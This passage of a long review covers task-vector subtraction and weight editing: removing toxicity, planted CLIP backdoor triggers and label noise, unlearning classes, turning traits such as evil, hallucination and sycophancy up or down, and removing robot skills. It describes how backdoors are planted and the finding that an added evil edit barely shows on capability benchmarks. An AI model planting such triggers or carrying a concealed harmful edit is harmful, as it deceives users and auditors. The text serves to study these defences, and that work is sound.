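| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2% and 34.7% |

The last cell has two figures because each toxicity vector gives a different edited model. Removing only the unique part lowered toxicity further and reduced performance on the controls less, so the method improved the trade-off between the two. The paper describes the ToxiGen result as a 47% reduction, but the score fell by 47 percentage points, or 59% of its original value.

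However, the controls are not very sensitive. Llama-2-7B solved only 14.6% of the mathematics problems before the edit, which leaves little room for a decline. The general-knowledge score fell from 41.7% to 39.5% or 39.7%. An earlier method called Model Surgery, which adjusts weights using a toxicity detector trained on the model's activations, did slightly better on RealToxicityPrompts and the controls but worse on ToxiGen.

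What counts as unique also depends on the other models in the comparison. When Damirchi and colleagues used only two of them, both chat models, control accuracy fell fastest as they subtracted more strongly. It fell more slowly with a larger and more varied pool. This fits the way the method works, since a useful ability that appears in the toxicity vector but in none of the others is subtracted along with the toxicity.

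### Removing a planted trigger

Backdoors should be easier to remove, because the trigger separates the affected inputs from the rest. Abdelraheem and colleagues planted backdoors in CLIP by adding a trigger to 3% of the training images and labelling those images as one chosen class. The trigger was a small patch, a faint overlay of noise or a slight warping of the image. After training, the model classified ordinary images normally but assigned almost any image with the trigger to the chosen class.

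To remove the backdoor, the researchers first strengthened it by fine-tuning the infected model on 2,000 more images with the trigger. They then subtracted the resulting weight change from the infected model's weights. Across three datasets and three triggers, the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class, fell from above 91% to below 2%. The models kept about 96% of their accuracy on clean images. With the patch trigger on ImageNet, for example, attack success fell from 93.6% to 2.0% and clean accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9%.

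A vector made on one dataset often worked on another. The vectors from ImageNet cut attack success to about 5% or less in models trained on two other datasets, even when the trigger pointed to a different class. But using a vector from another dataset sometimes greatly reduced clean accuracy. Removing the noise trigger from a scene classifier this way cut its clean accuracy from 74.8% to 62.9%.

The researchers then infected whole CLIP models with 500,000 image-caption pairs and compared subtraction with the more common defence of fine-tuning on clean data. In the smaller model with the patch trigger, the best clean-data method used 100,000 examples and left attack success at 4.1% and clean accuracy at 51.4%. Subtraction used 1,500 triggered examples and left attack success at 0.4% and clean accuracy at 59.3%. Gradient ascent on the triggered examples was competitive here, and in the largest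 model it removed all four triggers tested at least as completely as subtraction did. But it was harder to control, because clean accuracy often dropped sharply if training continued for more than an epoch or two.

All of these results depend on the defender knowing the trigger. For unknown triggers, Abdelraheem and colleagues used a program called DECREE to search for a small pattern that makes the model represent different images similarly. They then built the vector from images carrying that pattern. In the smaller model, this brought attack success below 1% for three triggers, but clean accuracy fell by up to 6 points. In the largest model, 15.3% of attacks with the patch still succeeded.

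DECREE cannot detect a fourth, more sophisticated attack called BadCLIP, so the defender would have nothing to subtract. When the trigger was known, subtraction reduced BadCLIP's success rate in the largest model from nearly 100% to 0.1%. The main obstacle is therefore finding the backdoor, which subtraction doesn't help with.

### Correcting corrupted training data

Wrong labels are a less obvious candidate for subtraction than triggers, because randomly mislabelled images share no pattern for a network to learn, and it can fit them only by memorising each one. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless treats both as tasks that a model has learned alongside its intended one. It assumes that the original training data are no longer available, so nobody can identify the corrupted examples.

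The method starts with a small set of new images, which the developer deliberately corrupts in the same way as the faulty model's training data. If the problem is random label errors, the developer gives the new images random labels. Fine-tuning the faulty model on this proxy set makes its errors worse, and the resulting change in weights is the vector to subtract. Since there are no clean labels to test against, the developer picks λ by checking how tightly the edited model groups similar images under one label.

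In one test, 60% of the labels in a set of small photographs were wrong, and CLIP reached only 51.9% accuracy after training on them. Subtracting the vector raised this to 91.8%, while subtracting a random vector of the same size left it at 52.0%. A model trained only on the correctly labelled images scored 98.4%. Across all the label-noise tests on CLIP, the method recovered about 69% of the accuracy lost to the errors. The vector came from images that the model had never seen, so subtracting it must have reversed some general change that learning from bad labels makes to the weights, rather than undoing particular memorised mistakes.

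That change seems easier to isolate in pre-trained networks, as the theory of disentanglement would suggest. Networks that started from random weights recovered only about 35% on average. One such network had 60.0% accuracy after training with 40% wrong labels, and the edit raised it to 65.8%. A random vector of the same size, which was harmless in CLIP, reduced this network's accuracy to 9.9%.

The method also removed patch triggers from CLIP, while fine-tuning on clean images left them fully effective. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs with real labelling errors. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.3%, while fine-tuning on the same number of correctly labelled images reached 71.6%. The gain may have been smaller because real errors follow patterns that random labels lack, such as confusing two similar garments.

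The edit also affected correct examples. As Mozafari and colleagues increased its strength, the model changed its answers on some training images that were supposed to be clean. Many of the first to change were mislabelled or ambiguous, but others were only unusual. A network may have to memorise unusual examples much as it memorises errors, in which case subtraction could make it forget them too.

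### Learning which part to subtract

In all the methods so far, someone fine-tunes a model on the unwanted material to obtain the vector. *Unmerge* starts instead from a single vector τ, the total change from training on wanted and unwanted data together, and calculates which part of it to take out. The method first runs both kinds of data through the network and records the main directions that each uses at the input of every layer. It then looks for the part τ_F that makes the following sum small:

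‖(τ − τ_F)P_F‖² + β‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖²

P_F and P_R are projections onto the main directions of the forget data and the retain data, and β and γ weight the second and third terms. The first term is small if what remains of τ hardly responds to the forget data. The second is small if the subtracted part hardly affects the retain data. The third keeps the overall edit small.

In the exact solution, the method subtracts a fraction 1/(1 + γ + βσ²) of τ along a forget direction whose cosine with the retain data is σ, so it subtracts less as the overlap grows. With β = 4 and γ = 0, it would subtract all of τ along a direction that the retain data don't use, 41% at a cosine of 0.6, and 20% along a fully shared direction. As usual, the final edit multiplies τ_F by a scaling coefficient.

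The goal in the main tests was to make ResNet-50, an image classifier, forget a group of related classes, such as five kinds of tree. The benchmark was a model retrained without those classes. Across three such requests on a pre-trained network, the retrained model averaged 80.5% on held-out images of the remaining classes, compared with 72.8% for plain subtraction of a forget vector and 79.3% for the best version of *Unmerge*. Accuracy on the forgotten classes was 2.3% after plain subtraction and 0.1% after *Unmerge*, and the edit took eight seconds on one graphics processor.

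*Unmerge* could not make the model forget individual images chosen at random, and trying to do so barely changed the model. When the images to be forgotten were half of those for each kind of tree, accuracy fell on the other half as well. The method removes what a set of examples has in common, so it can't delete only one person's records. In a preliminary test on the language model Llama-3.2-3B, using questions about invented authors, it gave slightly better forgetting than the strongest alternative tested, with almost the same general performance (0.630 against 0.633).

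### Editing only some layers

*Unmerge* also offers the clearest evidence on where in a network to subtract. Leaving the first 35 or 40 of ResNet-50's convolutional layers unchanged preserved the forgetting and raised accuracy on everything else by 2 to 5 points. The first layers of an image network detect edges and textures, which every class needs, while the last layers respond to particular kinds of objects. In the tree test, the overlap between forget and retain directions fell from 0.8–1.0 in the early layers to 0.4–0.6 in the last block. Forgetting a colour or texture would probably require edits to earlier layers.

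Toxic language may not be concentrated in the same way. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reduced toxicity through further training rather than subtraction, and found that the direction representing toxicity in one layer often had little in common with the direction in another. The training therefore targeted several widely spaced layers. It reduced toxicity by 6–24%, compared with 2–3% for an objective designed to remove hazardous knowledge.

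Selection can also happen within a layer. *MAAT* (2026) scores each dimension of a LoRA update by its importance to the forget data and subtracts only the top half. Other steps can harm retained abilities, so the procedure ends with repair training, which includes a penalty to stop the weights from drifting back towards the subtracted vector.

Another option is to produce a cleaner vector to begin with. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention layers and added an orthogonality penalty during training. In the largest CLIP model, the penalty lowered target accuracy by a further 10.18 points without hurting ImageNet accuracy.

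Layer selection made a large difference in an experiment that added a task vector instead of subtracting one. In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT, a 4-billion-weight chat model, on number theory. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into many separate features, to find 14 layers with a feature that responded much more to number theory than to other subjects. Adding the task vector to those layers raised number-theory accuracy from 29.6% to 39.4%. Adding it to all 34 layers gave only 30.0%, even with a separately tuned coefficient.

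The gain depended on which layers were edited. A slightly stricter threshold left 11 layers and produced no significant improvement in any of seven mathematical subjects, whereas a different set of 11 layers improved six of them. The same selection may not work for subtraction, because even if the edited layers are enough to add a skill, the untouched layers may still produce it after an attempt to remove it.

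### What a changed score can establish

These experiments compare a model's scores on fixed inputs before and after an edit. With a random vector as a control, they can show that a specific direction in the weights affects a specific behaviour, and how much the edit lowers performance on the other tasks the researchers measured. The same reasoning applies when researchers use subtraction to suppress traits in chat models.

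A low score does not show that the capability has gone. After the edit by Ilharco and colleagues, CLIP named only 2.7% of handwritten digits correctly, while guessing would give about 10%. A score so far below chance means that the model still had information about the digits, as with the inverted answers in the coloured-digit experiment. *Unmerge* found a related problem in methods that train a model to give wrong labels. These methods cut accuracy on the forgotten classes to below 10%, but the network's internal representations of those classes remained clearly separate from the rest. In a model that had never learned the classes, the two groups mixed. Relearning tests can show more directly whether the remaining information makes a capability easy to restore.

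The controls have a similar weakness, because a small loss on one is little evidence about abilities that nobody tested. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, ordinary subtraction at full strength lowered target accuracy by 30.1 points and ImageNet accuracy by only 1.6, but it lowered accuracy by 13.4 points on CIFAR-100, a second control that also consists of photographs of common objects. Testing on ImageNet alone would have made the edit look almost perfectly local. When the researchers carried a related form of subtraction almost to complete removal, the last eight-point drop in target accuracy came with a 25-point drop on the control.

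## Experiments that turn character traits up or down

A character trait is harder to edit in isolation than a digit class or a hidden trigger because it has no separate set of inputs. In September 2026, Perin and colleagues tried to edit three traits with weight changes computed from the model's own activations, which they call training-free task vectors. They also ran four other methods on the same tests, and some of those runs did severe damage that barely showed on one of the two control benchmarks.

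### From contrasting prompts to a weight change

The researchers ask the model 20 questions, each under five system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that call for the trait and five that discourage it. They sample ten answers to each question under each prompt, which gives 1,000 answers per side. An AI judge discards incoherent answers and those that don't fit their prompt. The researchers then run the remaining answers back through the model and record the activations at chosen layers. The steering vector s is the average activation for answers with the trait minus the average for answers without it.

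To turn s into a permanent edit, the method needs a change to a layer's weight matrix W that moves the layer's output in the same direction. It uses a standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, which splits W into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength σᵢ. The method takes the input directions vᵢ, flips any that point away from the layer's average input μ, and adds them up in proportion to their strengths:

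q = Σ sign(μ·vᵢ) σᵢ vᵢ

W_new = W + λ s̄qᵀ

Here s̄ is s rescaled to length 1. The added matrix s̄qᵀ has rank one, so it can shift the layer's output only along the direction s̄. For an input h, the size of the shift is λ(q·h).

Suppose W multiplies the first of two inputs by 3 and the second by 4, the average input is (1, −1), and s̄ is (0.6, 0.8). Then q = (3, −4). Before scaling by λ, the added matrix has the rows (1.8, −2.4) and (2.4, −3.2).

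Perin and colleagues prove three properties of this construction. The first, norm matching, is that the added matrix is as large overall as W. In the example, the squares of the entries in each matrix sum to 25. A λ of 0.04 therefore changes any layer by 4%, whatever the scale of its weights.

The steering property guarantees only that the edit never pushes the output for the average input against s̄. With λ = 0.04, the output for (1, −1) moves 0.28 along s̄, but the output for (−1, 1) would move just as far in the opposite direction, and the output for (4, 3) would not move at all.

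Linearity means that adding two edits gives the same result as building one edit from the sum of their steering vectors. Developers can therefore combine traits by adding edits and reverse a trait by changing the edit's sign. The summed edits match the single edit exactly only if both use the same μ. The researchers estimate μ separately from each trait's data, so the match is approximate.

All three properties concern a single matrix, and none of them implies that the model's answers will change as intended. The researchers edited only the matrices that produce the attention layers' output, mostly in the middle of the network. Editing the feed-forward layers gave weaker control and less coherent text.

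### Suppressing one trait

The tests come from an existing benchmark, Persona Vectors, and cover evil, hallucination (inventing facts) and sycophancy. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, judges each answer, scoring it from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. Since an AI judge also chose the answers used to make the steering vectors, a quirk in how it rates evil could affect both the edit and the score. The controls are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has school arithmetic problems that the model has to work through in writing.

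Without special instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024, scored 0.00 for evil and 3.60 for sycophancy, which left almost nothing to suppress. Perin and colleagues therefore used system prompts that elicit the trait and measured how far each edit lowered the score. They compared their method with activation steering, an ordinary task vector and two others:

- Steer2Edit also turns steering vectors into rank-one weight changes, but it strengthens or weakens individual attention heads and neurons according to how well their average output lines up with the vector.
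- Contrastive weight steering fine-tunes one copy of the model towards the trait and another towards its opposite, and uses the difference between the two copies as its vector.

The table shows Llama's trait scores after each single-trait edit. The last two columns show the lowest control score among the method's three edits.

| Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Lowest MMLU | Lowest GSM8K |
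|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 95.42 | 97.53 | 92.06 | 68.26 | 77.10 |
| Activation steering | 58.67 | 79.13 | 53.65 | 67.21 | 74.91 |
| Steer2Edit | 0.13 | 5.31 | 5.31 | 62.18 | 72.78 |
| Training-free task vector | 0.49 | 1.85 | 14.62 | 68.34 | 76.72 |
| Ordinary task vector | 8.59 | 26.02 | 32.29 | 66.96 | 75.59 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 1.64 | 3.26 | 24.91 | 64.21 | 0.30 |

The training-free vector cut the evil score from 95.42 to 0.49, while the ordinary task vector cut it to 8.59. Scores with the ordinary vector also varied more across prompts, with a standard deviation of 17.49 compared with 1.45 for the training-free vector, so some prompts probably still brought out a good deal of the trait.

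The most striking side effect is in the bottom row, where suppressing hallucination with contrastive weight steering lowered GSM8K from 77.10 to 0.30 but MMLU only to 64.21. MMLU is multiple choice, so it can miss a failure to write out a solution. The judge's coherence score fell from 90.74 to 65.15, which suggests the model still wrote fairly readable text while getting almost every GSM8K problem wrong. The cause is unclear, but a model pushed hard away from inventing facts may also stop committing to answers.

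The researchers ran the rival methods themselves to get all of these figures. They chose most of the edit strengths to amplify a trait as much as possible while keeping a coherence score of at least 70, then reversed the sign to suppress it. A rival method tuned for suppression might do better. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for its own method. At equal performance on the controls, the method beat the best activation steering by 17.2% on refusing disguised harmful requests and by 9.8% on truthfulness. That study used different models and targets, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict.

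On the second model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Steer2Edit lowered the hallucination score from 79.94 to 34.31, but the model stopped working, with coherence falling to 0.09 and MMLU to 24.11, about what guessing would give. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, found the same problem in standard unlearning methods, so they scored response quality separately. When they used gradient ascent to remove an impolite persona from Llama-3.1-8B, the model scored 73.7 out of 100 for forgetting and 1.1 for response quality. Another method made the model much less likely to repeat its earlier rude answers, but it still gave new ones. Their own method trains the model so that its internal state when prompted to show a trait resembles its state when prompted to show the opposite. This suppressed five personas in six models but moderately reduced general ability.

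### Removing three traits together

Edits that do little damage individually can do serious damage when combined. Subtracting ordinary task vectors for evil, hallucination and sycophancy one at a time lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 1.2, 1.5 and 0.4 points respectively. When Perin and colleagues subtracted all three together, the GSM8K score fell by 44.2 points, to 32.90, and MMLU fell to 59.62. The hallucination score was 44.71, compared with 26.02 after subtracting the hallucination vector alone. This fits the earlier finding that interference grows as edits move a model further from its original weights.

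The three training-free vectors combined much better on Llama. All three trait scores were below 2, with MMLU at 68.36 and GSM8K at 79.15. But coherence under the sycophancy prompts fell to 61.14, compared with 90.24 after the sycophancy edit alone. The drop did not show up in either of the control benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K.

The ranking on GSM8K was different for Qwen. The unedited model scored 78.54. After all three subtractions, it scored 74.00 with ordinary task vectors and 69.60 with training-free vectors. However, the ordinary vectors reduced coherence under the evil prompts to 43.15. Testing each edit separately, or testing the combination on only one model, would not have revealed much of this.

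### Spillover between traits

An edit aimed at one trait often changed the others. The table shows Llama's scores under prompts for each trait, after suppression with a single training-free vector.

| Trait the edit suppresses | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.42 | 97.53 | 92.06 |
| Evil | 0.49 | 93.79 | 71.32 |
| Hallucination | 26.22 | 1.85 | 50.57 |
| Sycophancy | 63.29 | 89.27 | 14.62 |

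Suppressing hallucination cut the evil score by 69 points, but suppressing evil cut the hallucination score by less than 4. On Qwen, the hallucination edit reduced the evil score to 0.02, slightly lower than the edit meant to suppress evil did. Some of the asymmetry may come from the larger size of the hallucination edit, which changed 17 of Llama's layers while the other two edits changed six each, so the asymmetry doesn't establish that evil depends on hallucination.

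Spillover is also common in activation steering, which supplies the direction for these weight edits. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in three models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of similarity between two steering vectors can predict both effects in such a pair, because the similarity is the same in both directions. The best of these measures explained only 23% of the variation in side effects.

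In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from agreement to see whether reducing sycophancy also makes a model contradict users who are right. On topics where the model had agreed with two contradictory opinions, agreement fell by 89%. Agreement with correct factual statements, such as "the Earth is round", fell by 14% from a similar starting level. A benchmark that includes only mistaken or opinionated users would either count both drops as successes or miss the second one.

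Trait edits can also affect whether a model refuses harmful requests, which neither MMLU nor GSM8K measures. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, studied a related way of changing weights. They added a trait's steering vector to the activations during fine-tuning, so that the weights had to change less to produce the trait, and removed the vector afterwards. When they targeted hallucination, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama and from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen, but both models still hallucinated heavily. MMLU scores changed by no more than about two points.

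That side effect made the models safer, perhaps because steering counteracted damage that the hallucination data had done to refusals. When sycophancy was the target, Llama's score worsened from 8.2% to 11.9% on the same benchmark but improved on another. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes are weak evidence. But the large ones show that refusals can change greatly while the MMLU score stays stable.

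### Losing the trait or ignoring the prompt

In the suppression tests by Perin and colleagues, the prompts told the model to display a trait that it otherwise hardly showed, so a low score could mean either that the edit had weakened the trait or that it had made the model worse at following such instructions. The second explanation would also account for some of the spillover.

The researchers also tested the edits on other benchmarks, with different questions and scoring. On Llama, all six suppression results improved, but not by much. Accuracy rose from 50.06% to 55.48% on a test of moral judgement and from 37.58% to 39.17% on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. Sycophancy fell from 95.25 to 92.09 on questions about language technology and from 83.48 to 75.31 on questions about politics. The same edit had lowered sycophancy by 77 points on the original benchmark.

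The two sycophancy tests measure different things, since unedited Llama, without special prompts, scored 3.60 on one and 95.25 on the other. The edits have some effect beyond the prompts that produced them, but the near-zero scores in the main results don't indicate how large that effect is.

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from a different method. The researchers paired 25 questions with instructions to answer falsely and with instructions to answer truthfully, then identified which inputs to each layer were more active while the model processed the prompts for false answers. They scored each weight by combining this difference in activity with the weight's size, and rescaled the top-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix. They counted an answer as honest if it matched the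 unedited model's answer to the plain question.

In five models instructed to deceive, editing the weights raised the average honesty rate from 63.0% to 84.9%, compared with 77.4% for a system prompt demanding honesty. When the instructions were to write sexist answers, a separate edit cut the share of sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3%. Also adding an instruction to be fair lowered it to 11.9%.

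The edits worked at least partly by making the models less obedient. In Llama, the edit against sexism also made the model more honest when ordered to lie, although the researchers had built that edit without any prompts about lying. The honesty edit did not reduce lies that a model told because of an incentive. In four models, it also reduced compliance with legitimate requests for false statements by 8 to 29 points, mostly because the models corrected the facts instead. Results were mixed in longer conversations, where two of four models became less honest after the edit.

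Saving an edit in the weights does not ensure that the behaviour will last. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, wrote a preference for brevity into five models, which cut the average length of their short answers from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. After ordinary fine-tuning on instruction data, three models kept the whole effect, one lost most of it and one lost all of it. The fine-tuning had barely changed the edit itself, so some other change must have made the last two models' answers longer again.

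### Turning a trait up

Ordinary task vectors can set a trait's strength quite finely. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards the high and low ends of five standard personality traits. When they added one vector at a time, the correlation between λ and the model's score on a personality questionnaire was above 0.9. The agreeableness score, for instance, ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale. Control weakened when they combined vectors for all five traits, and the average correlation fell to 0.58 with plain addition.

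The same control works for harmful traits. When Perin and colleagues added the evil vector to Llama instead of subtracting it, the evil score rose from 0.00 to 63.26 with no instruction to be evil in the prompt. MMLU barely changed, from 68.26 to 68.27, and GSM8K fell from 77.10 to 76.42. An ordinary task vector raised the evil score further, to 95.62, but lowered GSM8K to 59.97. The training-free edit is therefore weaker but harder to notice. In Ministral-3-14B-Instruct, a larger model from another developer, it raised the evil score from 0 to 68.51 and changed MMLU by at most 0.1 points.

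A capability benchmark would therefore not reveal this kind of harmful edit, so anyone checking an edited model has to test for the trait itself. Reading the answers would reveal the edit, and Llama's coherence score of 70.55 was also low, just above the researchers' cut-off. The edits that remove and add evil are the same matrix with opposite signs, which is why Perin and colleagues warn of misuse and call for audits and controlled deployment.

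Other methods work less evenly in both directions. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that steering with ready-made vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, achieved 68–98% of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built vector did. Vectors for conformist roles had weak and inconsistent effects and did not produce a matching increase in sycophancy. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues reversed their honesty edit by strengthening the selected weights, Llama lied about 12 points more often, but its accuracy on neutral questions fell by 7 points, and asking the unedited model to lie worked better.

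## Audits of robot skills and tests of whether removal lasts

Some of the trait edits left a chat model fluent but unable to do school arithmetic, though its score on a multiple-choice benchmark barely changed. Robot control is a stricter test because each movement changes what the robot sees next, so a small early mistake can ruin the whole task even if the error on any single step looks small. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted one skill at a time from a simulated robot's control model, then had the robot attempt that skill and all the others from start to finish.

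### One skill removed, ten skills tested

The model, MergeVLA, has about 1.4 billion weights. It takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. One version had learned ten tabletop tasks from the LIBERO-Goal benchmark. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the starting model on that task alone to get a task vector for the skill, then subtracted the vector from the ten-task model. The subtraction takes less than a second on an ordinary processor, but training each single-task copy took 6 to 18 hours.

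The table shows the effect of subtracting each vector at full strength. Every success rate comes from 20 attempts. The last column averages the success rates of the other nine skills, each as a share of its rate before the edit.

| Skill subtracted | Success before | Success after | Controls kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 95% | 0% | 44% |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 100% | 0% | 64% |
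| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 95% | 5% | 51% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 100% | 0% | 65% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 100% | 15% | 64% |
| Put the bowl on the stove | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| Turn on the stove | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Put the bowl on the cabinet | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 95% | 0% | 0% |

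Wang and colleagues count a target skill as suppressed if its success rate falls to 20% or less. They count an edit as separating the target from the controls if the other skills still succeed at least 40% of the time on average. By these rules, the first five edits separated the target from the controls, the next three did not suppress the target, and the last two made the robot fail at everything.

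The three resistant edits were also harmful. Subtracting the vector for turning on the stove left that skill intact and cut the other nine to 37% of their original success. The paper's figures for each skill don't support its description of the control scores in these cases as high. Putting the bowl on the cabinet counts as resistant because it still succeeded 30% of the time, but the controls did even worse, so this edit was close to a general collapse.

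Other checks suggest that the successful edits did target a skill. A random vector of the same size lowered success at opening the middle drawer only to 75%. When the researchers reworded the drawer instruction in three ways, the unedited model succeeded 80–95% of the time and the edited model never did, so the edit had not merely blocked one phrase. However, the random vector cut success at the top-drawer task from 95% to 40%. Some skills are evidently so fragile that almost any edit of this size will damage them.

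### Results from new starting positions

The researchers then searched for the lowest strength at which each of the five successful edits still reduced success on the target task to zero. For the middle drawer, lowering the strength from 1 to 0.75 raised average success on three control tasks from 38% to 75%. They then tested the tuned edits with the objects in starting positions not used for tuning.

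| Skill subtracted | Strength | Target successes | Controls kept | Success on worst control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer | 0.75 | 0 of 20 | 78% | 35% |
| Wine bottle on cabinet | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Top drawer and bowl | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 48% | 0% |
| Push the plate | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Cream cheese in bowl | 1.25 | 0 of 20 | 4% | 0% |

All five target skills stayed at zero successes, although 20 failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%. The control skills kept 52% of their baseline on average. Four of the five edits completely disabled at least one skill they were supposed to leave alone, which testing only the target skills would have missed.

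Removing the last traces of a skill can destroy most of the others, as the cream cheese task shows. At an edit strength of 1.0, the robot still succeeded at that task in 3 of 20 attempts and kept 64% of its other skills. At 1.25, it no longer succeeded at the task, but it also lost nearly all its other skills. At 1.5, all ten edits reduced success on their target tasks to zero, including the three that had previously failed to do so, but by then the edits were breaking the model.

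The right strength can also differ between vectors that encode the same skill, because it depends on chance events in training. Wang and colleagues trained the middle-drawer copy three times with the same settings, varying only the order of the data. Subtracting each vector at full strength left drawer success at 0%, 70% and 5%. The full table of ten skills is based on one training run per skill.

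Editing only part of the model helped in one case. The researchers subtracted the drawer vector from the part that processes images and language, and left the part that produces movements unchanged. Drawer success still fell to zero, and the three controls averaged 70% instead of 38%. When they edited only a third of the language model's layers, the three skills they tested stayed at 80–100%. That edit also subtracted less of the vector, so the result doesn't prove that each skill is spread across all the layers.

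### Comparison with gradient methods and retraining

Some alternatives to subtraction use data from the tasks. Wang and colleagues tested three of them on the middle-drawer task: gradient ascent, and two methods that also train on the skills to keep, gradient difference and NegGrad+. Retraining the model from the start on the other nine tasks should give the best possible result.

| Method | Target successes | Average control success | Worst control |
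|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 20 of 20 | 93.3% | 85% |
| Subtraction | 0 of 20 | 73.9% | 35% |
| Gradient ascent | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% |
| NegGrad+ | 0 of 20 | 66.1% | 0% |
| Gradient difference | 0 of 20 | 88.3% | 35% |
| Retraining without the skill | 0 of 20 | 95.6% | 85% |

Subtraction did better than two of the three gradient methods and needed no data during the edit, provided that someone had already trained the single-task copy. But this comparison used the skill on which subtraction had worked best. This edit kept 78% of the controls' baseline, compared with 52% for the average edit, so subtraction might do considerably worse on another skill. The researchers also tried only one training budget for each gradient method.

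Retraining did not harm the controls, so the robot did not need the drawer skill to perform the other nine. The losses after subtraction therefore came from the method, not from an unavoidable dependence between the tasks.

### Removing several skills at once

A developer may want to remove more than one behaviour. Wang and colleagues subtracted two to five of the separable skills together, lowering the strength as they added skills so that the total edit stayed about the same size. When they subtracted two, success on both fell to zero, but the remaining skills averaged only 10%. When they subtracted three or more, the robot could no longer do anything. Similarly, Llama could still do arithmetic after being edited with an ordinary task vector for any one of three traits, but not after all three edits were combined.

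Making the edits one after the other was no better. Success at putting the bowl on the stove had stayed at 100% after the drawer edit, but it dropped to zero when the researchers also subtracted the vector for putting the wine bottle on the cabinet. They then tried adjusting the two vectors to remove any overlap with each other or with the skills to keep. The robot still failed at everything when they subtracted the adjusted vectors at full strength. At half strength, it could still do the control task, but it also performed the two unwanted skills in 15–40% of attempts. There was little overlap to remove, since the vectors were already almost orthogonal.

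A removed target can also come back after later removals. *CATA* (2026) attributes this to conflicts between vectors, where a later edit partly cancels an earlier one. Its method also uses subtraction, but builds every vector from the same pre-trained model, keeps only a chosen percentage of each vector's entries, and stores earlier vectors so that it can account for them when handling each new request. In the robot tests, the removed skills did not return, and the edits damaged only the other skills.

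### Other tasks and other robots

Wang and colleagues repeated the audit with two larger control models, OpenVLA-7B and π0.5, and with three more sets of tasks. The last column of the table gives the average success of the controls over all the edits in a set, including edits that failed to suppress their target.

| Model | Set of tasks | Edits that separated target from controls | Average control success |
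|---|---|---|---|
| MergeVLA | Goal | 5 of 10 | 37.7% |
| OpenVLA-7B | Goal | 3 of 3 | 50.8% |
| π0.5 | Goal | 3 of 4 | 54.6% |
| MergeVLA | Spatial | 0 of 4 | 61.7% |
| MergeVLA | Object | 0 of 4 | 5.8% |
| MergeVLA | Long | 0 of 4 | 11.7% |
| π0.5 | Long | 0 of 4 | 3.3% |

The pattern on the Goal tasks also appeared in both other models, even though they represent movements differently. OpenVLA-7B did better than its average suggests, because its controls had averaged only 60% before the edits. On the other sets of tasks, no edit removed a skill while leaving the rest working. The high average for Spatial comes mostly from two edits that had almost no effect, even on their targets.

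The Object tasks all require the robot to pick something up and put it in a basket, and the Long tasks combine steps that several of them share. This overlap would explain why the control tasks failed along with the target tasks, and it fits the theory that edits cause damage when tasks rely on the same features. Wang and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they did not measure the overlap directly.

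The overlap does not show up in the similarity between task vectors. The average cosine was between 0.013 and 0.014 in all four sets of tasks, while average control success ranged from 5.8% to 61.7%. Among eight of the Goal skills, a vector's similarity to another skill's vector also had almost no correlation with the damage it did to that skill (−0.03 across 56 pairs).

They had slightly more success predicting which targets would resist subtraction. They moved the model a small distance along the edit and measured how much its internal activations changed on the target task compared with the other tasks. On the Goal tasks, a larger relative change usually meant that subtraction would suppress the target (rank correlation 0.72). On the Spatial tasks, the only skill that subtraction suppressed had the smallest relative change of the four. The measure does not predict damage to controls. Even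 on the Goal tasks, it did not predict the two general collapses.

### Relearning the drawer skill

A robot that fails a task in all 20 trials may still retain most of what it needs to succeed. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained the edited model on the middle-drawer task again, and gave the same training to the unedited model and to the starting model, which had never learned the task.

| Steps of training | 0 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
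|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that never learned the skill | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| Model with the skill subtracted | 0% | 85% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Unedited model | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 95% |

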